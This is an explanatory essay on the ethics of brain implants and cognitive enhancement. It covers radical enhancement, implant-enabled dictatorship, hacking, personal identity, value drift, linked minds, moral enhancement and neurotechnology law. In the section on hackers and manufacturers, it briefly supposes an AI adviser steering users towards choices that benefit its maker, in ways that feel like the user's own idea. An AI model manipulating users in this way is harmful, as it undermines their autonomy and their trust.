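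Strong amplification would change this. If an implant doubled a programmer's output, her employer could promote the people who produced the most. Her colleagues could then lose their careers by refusing surgery, even though nobody had ordered them to have it.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but has argued since 2010 against radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond anything humans can do now. He thinks many things matter to us because we are human, and might mean little to a very different kind of being. A mathematician may love her subject partly because proofs are hard and she shares the struggle with colleagues. If every theorem she cared about became obvious to her, she would lose those reasons to love it. She might also have little to talk about with friends who had refused the operation.

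Nick Bostrom and other defenders of enhancement reply that enhanced lives could contain experiences as far beyond ours as an adult's are beyond a child's. Adults don't usually mourn their lost interest in noughts and crosses, and an enhanced mathematician could likewise move on to harder theorems. But the comparison is only partly reassuring, because children grow up alongside their friends and follow a path their parents have already taken, while the first radically enhanced people would have no one to follow.

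Agar's argument seems to give someone who likes her present life a good reason to refuse radical enhancement. It is a weaker reason to stop other people from enhancing themselves, since they may care less about staying close to ordinary human life.

Agar's second argument concerns other people. Most of us accept experiments on mice to develop medicines for humans because we think humans have a higher moral status. Agar fears that enhancement could produce "post-persons" with a higher status than ours, and that sacrificing ordinary people for them in an emergency might then be justified. If so, creating post-persons would wrong everyone who was not enhanced.

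Allen Buchanan, another philosopher, replies that moral status has a threshold. On his view, anyone who can reason about right and wrong and answer for their actions has full status, and more intelligence doesn't raise it. Einstein had no more right to life than his postman. Agar can answer that mice don't recognise the threshold between them and us, so we might not recognise the next one either. That is possible, but it gives us no reason to think a higher threshold exists.

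Ordinary people could be in danger even if Buchanan is right, because enhanced people would only have to believe they had a higher status and be powerful enough to act on that belief. Colonial rulers often justified their treatment of other peoples by claiming a higher status that they did not have.

### Could implants make a dictatorship permanent?

Rafferty (2021) argues that brain-computer interfaces could make lasting worldwide totalitarianism more likely. A dictator can watch what people do and say, but a careful opponent can still hide her thoughts. An implant that read her attitudes would expose her before she told anyone. One that could also alter her brain activity might cause pain whenever she had a rebellious thought, or prevent her from feeling angry at the state.

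Dictatorships usually end through revolts, coups or foreign invasion. Rafferty thinks implants could prevent revolts and coups, and nuclear weapons could deter invasion. The economist Bryan Caplan suggested that a totalitarian state would need to control the whole world to last, because otherwise its people would see others living better. With implants, the state could make its people loyal even if they saw this.

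Rafferty argues that the rest of the world would then follow one country at a time, because democracies would still sometimes become dictatorships but would never change back.

Suppose that each democracy has a 0.5% chance of becoming a dictatorship in any year, and each dictatorship has a 1% chance of becoming a democracy. In the long run, about two-thirds of countries would be democracies. If implants made it impossible for dictatorships to become democracies, half of the original democracies would be dictatorships in about 140 years, and 99% in about 920.

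The result changes a lot if implants don't work perfectly. If dictatorships still have a 0.1% chance of ending each year, about one country in six will be a democracy in the long run. If democracies also become ten times more stable, the share returns to two-thirds. One critic suggests that implants might help democracies by checking that members of the security forces mean it when they swear to defend the constitution. Many people would find that sinister too, but it shows that implants wouldn't necessarily favour dictators.

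An early draft of the argument included rough probabilities for the next 100 years.

| Step | Cautious estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful interfaces exist and are in wide use | 70% | 85% |
| Some country uses them to control its people | 30% | 70% |
| This kind of rule spreads worldwide | 5% | 10% |
| It reaches nearly everyone | 90% | 95% |
| It lasts indefinitely | 90% | 95% |
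| All five | 0.85% | 5.4% |

For comparison, Caplan guessed the chance of lasting world totalitarianism at 5% over 1,000 years, or about 0.5% a century. But the totals in the table don't measure how much implants add to the danger, since some of those worlds might have become totalitarian without implants.

The 70% in the first row is probably too high. It came from the assumption that powerful interfaces would be easier to build than AGI, which looks much less likely after the past few years of progress in AI. If AGI comes first, a dictator could use it to monitor phones and cameras, and perhaps to run security forces that never rebel, so he would have little need for brain implants.

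Reading political opinions would also be far harder than reading attempted speech, because complex thoughts take a different form in each brain. In a country of 50 million people where 1% are dissidents, a detector that is right 99% of the time would identify 495,000 dissidents and wrongly accuse 495,000 loyal citizens. A fair court couldn't use it, though a dictator might not care about the mistakes. People might also learn to think about rebellion in ways the detector missed.

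A regime would also have to put the implants in. If each surgical robot did ten operations a day, 300 days a year, 1,000 robots would need about 17 years to operate on all 50 million people. But they could operate on 500,000 officials, officers and police in two months. The dictator might need to control only these people, since a coup or a successful revolt usually requires some of them to change sides.

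Rafferty considers several defences but isn't confident in any of them. Governments could ban implants for non-medical use, but they might drop the ban in a crisis. They couldn't easily keep the technology from dictators, because implants don't require a rare material like enriched uranium. Companies could develop good wearable devices that only read the brain, in the hope of reducing demand for implants, but this might increase demand instead. An electromagnetic pulse could disable the devices and free their users, but it wouldn't immediately undo habits they had learned over years of reward and punishment.

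All of these dangers are much greater with an implant that can write to the brain. A device that only decodes movement could still expose private information, but it couldn't make anyone loyal. A sensible precaution is to build limits on stimulation into the hardware, where a later software update couldn't remove them.

### Hackers and manufacturers

Hackers, as well as governments, might misuse an implant. A wireless implant depends on a radio link, software on a phone or computer, and the company that sends out updates. A hacker who broke into the company's update system might reach every customer's brain, rather than just the one they might reach through a single person's phone.

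Rafferty lists password theft, blackmail and physical harm among the risks that earlier researchers identified. With a device that writes to the brain, an attacker might also cause pain or change someone's mood. The victim of a stolen password can usually work out that something is wrong, but someone whose implant made her slightly more trusting might not notice the change.

Erler and Müller want security standards for these devices, and want manufacturers to be liable when a device malfunctions and the user isn't to blame. They point out that blame could be hard to establish. Even if a recording showed that a harmful command to a robotic arm came from the user's brain, the command might have come from a passing thought she couldn't control.

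The manufacturer could also cause problems without breaking any law. When the American company Second Sight ran short of money and stopped supporting its retinal implants, it left more than 350 people with ageing devices in their eyes. An enhanced person would face a similar risk for as long as she had her implant. If her brain had adapted to the device over ten years, turning it off might leave her less capable than she was before the operation, so she would find it hard to refuse if the company raised its prices.

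Erler and Müller also worry that an AI adviser might steer its users towards choices that benefit the company that made it. Users would find this harder to notice if the advice felt like their own idea. Implants could give buyers some protection if they worked without the company's servers, had an off switch that didn't rely on software, and used a published design that other firms could maintain.

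### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Suppose a surgeon replaces 1% of a woman's neurons each month with electronic parts that do exactly the same job. She thinks and behaves just as before, and after 100 months she has no biological neurons left. If she has ceased to exist, at which operation did it happen?

It is hard to believe that the 50th or 51st operation killed her, since each replaced only one neuron in a hundred. The same reasoning works for every operation, so it seems to follow that she survived them all. This isn't a proof, because small changes can add up. A man can go bald by losing one hair at a time, even though no single hair makes the difference.

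The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that we know enough to accept such operations. Her first concern is that an electronic part might process signals like a neuron without producing any conscious experience, in which case the woman's inner life could fade while she went on talking normally. David Chalmers thinks this is unlikely because, halfway through, the woman would insist that she saw bright red while experiencing only a dull pink, and no fault in her reasoning would explain such a large mistake. His argument makes fading hard to believe but doesn't rule it out.

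Schneider has suggested testing whether a chip can support conscious experience by temporarily replacing part of someone's brain with one and asking whether any experience has gone missing. If the person said yes, that would be important evidence. But if the chip copied the function of the neurons perfectly, the person would report no change even if some experience had gone missing.

Schneider's second doubt is about identity. Many people who want to merge with machines think that a person is a pattern of information, which can continue in a different material. She objects that a pattern can be copied. If a computer ran two copies of the woman, they would be two people living separate lives, so they couldn't both be her. Having her pattern is therefore not enough to make something her. Defenders of the pattern view can reply that the pattern must also continue without branching, as it does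 in the gradual operations.

Theories of personal identity disagree about the case:

- *Psychological continuity.* A person survives as long as each stage of her mental life leads to the next in the right way. On most versions of this view, the woman survives all 100 operations.
- *Biological continuity.* A person is a living human organism. She could survive the replacement of much of her cortex, because her body would stay alive, but she would end when no living organism remained.
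- *Derek Parfit's view.* There may be no definite answer, and we shouldn't worry about it too much. What matters is how strongly her later memories, intentions and character are connected to her present ones.

Agar argues that it would be irrational for a person to replace her whole brain with a machine, because she would lose everything if the machine weren't conscious. By refusing, she would lose only the extra benefits of being a machine, some of which biological medicine might supply anyway. This seems right for a healthy person who is unsure whether she would survive the replacement, but a dying person has much less to lose.

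Real enhancement differs from the thought experiment because it is meant to change how someone thinks. Suppose each upgrade leaves 99% of the connections between a person's old and new character intact. After 100 upgrades, about 37% remain, and after 300, about 5%. Someone who thinks psychological continuity is enough for survival could say the person survived, because each stage led smoothly to the next. Parfit would say that little of what matters had survived. Ordinary life also changes people greatly, as a woman of 70 can see from the diary she kept at 10.

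An implant that leaves nearly all of the brain intact raises little doubt about whether the same person survives. Even one with a million channels might destroy only about one neuron in a thousand. The doubt becomes serious in Trent McConaghy's plan, where the computer does most of the thinking and continues after the brain dies. Adding the computer wouldn't kill the person, but they might still die when their brain does, even if it was doing little of the thinking by then.

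### Would smarter people keep their values?

Intelligence helps people get what they want but doesn't determine what they want, so a thief who became smarter could still steal. But learning often changes people's values, because many values depend partly on factual beliefs. For example, someone who becomes convinced that fish feel pain may stop eating them.

This kind of change is welcome when it comes from understanding more. An implant could also change values accidentally if it affected the brain systems that control motivation. Suppose an upgrade makes a banker much better at her job but slightly less sympathetic to other people. She might keep the upgrade for the money, and then care less about the sympathy she had lost. If later upgrades had the same effect, she would mind each further loss less than the one before.

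Asking someone after an upgrade whether she approves of how it changed her wouldn't help much, because the changed person would be answering. She could write down beforehand which changes she would reject, and let friends without implants compare her behaviour with the list. If they found one of those changes, her doctors could reverse the upgrade even if she had come to like it. But this would give her old self power over her new one, who might have changed her mind for good reasons.

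Competition could push a whole society's values in one direction. If people with less sympathy earned more and could buy better implants sooner, they would gain influence without anyone planning it. A society afraid of such changes might instead use implants to make its present values permanent. If a society had done this in 1700, it might still accept slavery.

### Linked minds and counting people

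If implants linked many brains closely enough, it might be unclear how many people there were. Suppose 1,000 people join a network and come to share the same beliefs and aims. If the law gives the network one vote, 999 people lose theirs. If it gives the network 1,000 votes, one mind controls them all and can gain more by recruiting new members.

The link would have to be very rich before this became a real problem. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian conjoined twins whose brains are connected at the thalamus, seem to share some sensations, including some of what each sees. They still have separate personalities and preferences, and everyone counts them as two people. Adults joined by the proposed links would probably remain more separate than the Hogans, because their brains developed apart.

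A practical rule would be to count the people who could live separate lives if they were disconnected. This works well for temporary links but less well for two people linked since childhood, because they might have divided up memories and skills so thoroughly that neither could manage alone. Courts would face a similar problem if a linked pair committed a crime that only one of them had wanted to commit.

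The problem also affects moral theories that add up people's welfare. If a painful experience spreads across two linked brains, it isn't obvious whether one person is suffering or two. The answer may depend on whether we count brains or streams of experience.

### Greater power without better morals

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement could be disastrous unless people also became more moral. They had drugs and genetic engineering in mind, but the argument applies equally to implants. Smarter people would speed up science, and science makes it easier to do enormous harm. In the middle of the twentieth century, only a few states could destroy civilisation. Persson and Savulescu think that biological weapons and other technologies could give that power to many more people, perhaps millions.

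Suppose that each person able to cause a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The total risk is about 0.1% a year if 1,000 people have that ability and about 63% if a million do, even if the average person is no more malicious or careless than before.

Persson and Savulescu concluded that moral enhancement, such as using drugs or genetic changes to make people more altruistic and fair, is urgent. Gordon and Ragonese write in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that this conclusion also gives us at least one good reason to consider opposing further cognitive enhancement if safe moral enhancement is a long way off.

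John Harris, a philosopher who supports enhancement, objects that this would delay discoveries that save lives. He also thinks better reasoning would do much to improve how people behave. It may reduce harm that comes from prejudice or false beliefs, but people often know what is right and don't do it.

Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, objects that holding back cognitive enhancement could hold back moral enhancement too. Nobody knows how to make people reliably more moral, finding out would take a great deal of science, and smarter scientists may be the most likely to make the necessary discoveries. Gordon and Ragonese develop the same objection.

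Moral enhancement would also have to reach almost everyone. Suppose it worked perfectly on 99% of the million people able to cause a catastrophe. The other 10,000 would still create a risk of about 1% a year. The real figure would probably be higher, because the most dangerous people would be the least likely to volunteer. Making the treatment compulsory would solve that problem, but it would give governments a power that dictators would want, the power to change their citizens' motives.

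A safer approach is to make catastrophes harder to cause. Companies that make DNA can refuse orders for dangerous viruses, and governments can stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines. Smarter people could improve these defences as well as the weapons. Persson and Savulescu would reply that destroying something is usually easier than protecting it, which is hard to deny for biological weapons. Their argument is therefore a good reason to strengthen defences before enhancement becomes common, but a much weaker reason to wait for a morality drug that may never exist.

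### What the rules cover in 2026

Most of the new laws on neurotechnology protect brain data, and few deal directly with enhancement. The main exception is the legally non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's 194 member states adopted in November 2025.

Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* reports that, under UNESCO's Recommendation, states should prohibit direct or indirect pressure to use enhancement, prohibit uses that undermine human dignity, identity or equal opportunity, and produce guidance on which enhancements are acceptable. A brochure from UNESCO's national commissions adds that healthy children should not use neurotechnology to improve their performance, workers should be free to opt out, and nobody should use it for social control.

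These provisions address most of the dangers, but governments would find some of them very hard to apply. A government could stop employers from ordering staff to get implants, but it could hardly stop them from promoting the most productive people, even if that pressured everyone else to get them. The equal opportunity provision is also unclear. Almost any expensive enhancement that worked would give its buyers an advantage, as private tutoring does, so a strict reading would ban nearly all of them until they were cheap.

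Chile has gone further in binding law, amending its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information derived from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data that one of its headsets had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped start the reform. Cornejo-Plaza (2024) describes Emotiv's products as "neuroenhancement", but the case was about the data, not whether the company should sell enhancement.

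Chile's health authority decided in 2024 that Emotiv's headset wasn't a medical device, because the company didn't sell it for diagnosis or treatment. According to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, this leaves it unclear who regulates what such products infer about their users. A bill with more detailed rules had passed the Senate but was still before the lower house in April 2026.

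Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* reports that ten US states have drafted bills on neural data and four have passed them. Colorado's law covers neural data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person, so it might not cover a company that used brain recordings to work out a customer's mood. Antonopoulos's *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* explains that, because there is no comprehensive federal privacy law, the Federal Trade Commission has to rely on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

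British law doesn't automatically give brain data its strongest protection. A citizens' jury of 20 people, commissioned by the UK's data regulator, wanted a separate legal category for it, according to Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar*. In an October 2026 report, the UN Secretary-General called for a ban on coercive and abusive uses of neurotechnology. The report also warned that courts might one day use recordings from a gaming headset as evidence, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026).

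Privacy laws like Colorado's control what companies do with recordings, so they would do little about an implant that changed its owner's motives without storing any data. For now, the main legal barrier to enhancement is that implants need approval as medical devices. Regulators such as the FDA check whether a device is safe and does what its maker claims, not whether it would start a race between workers or help a future government control its citizens.
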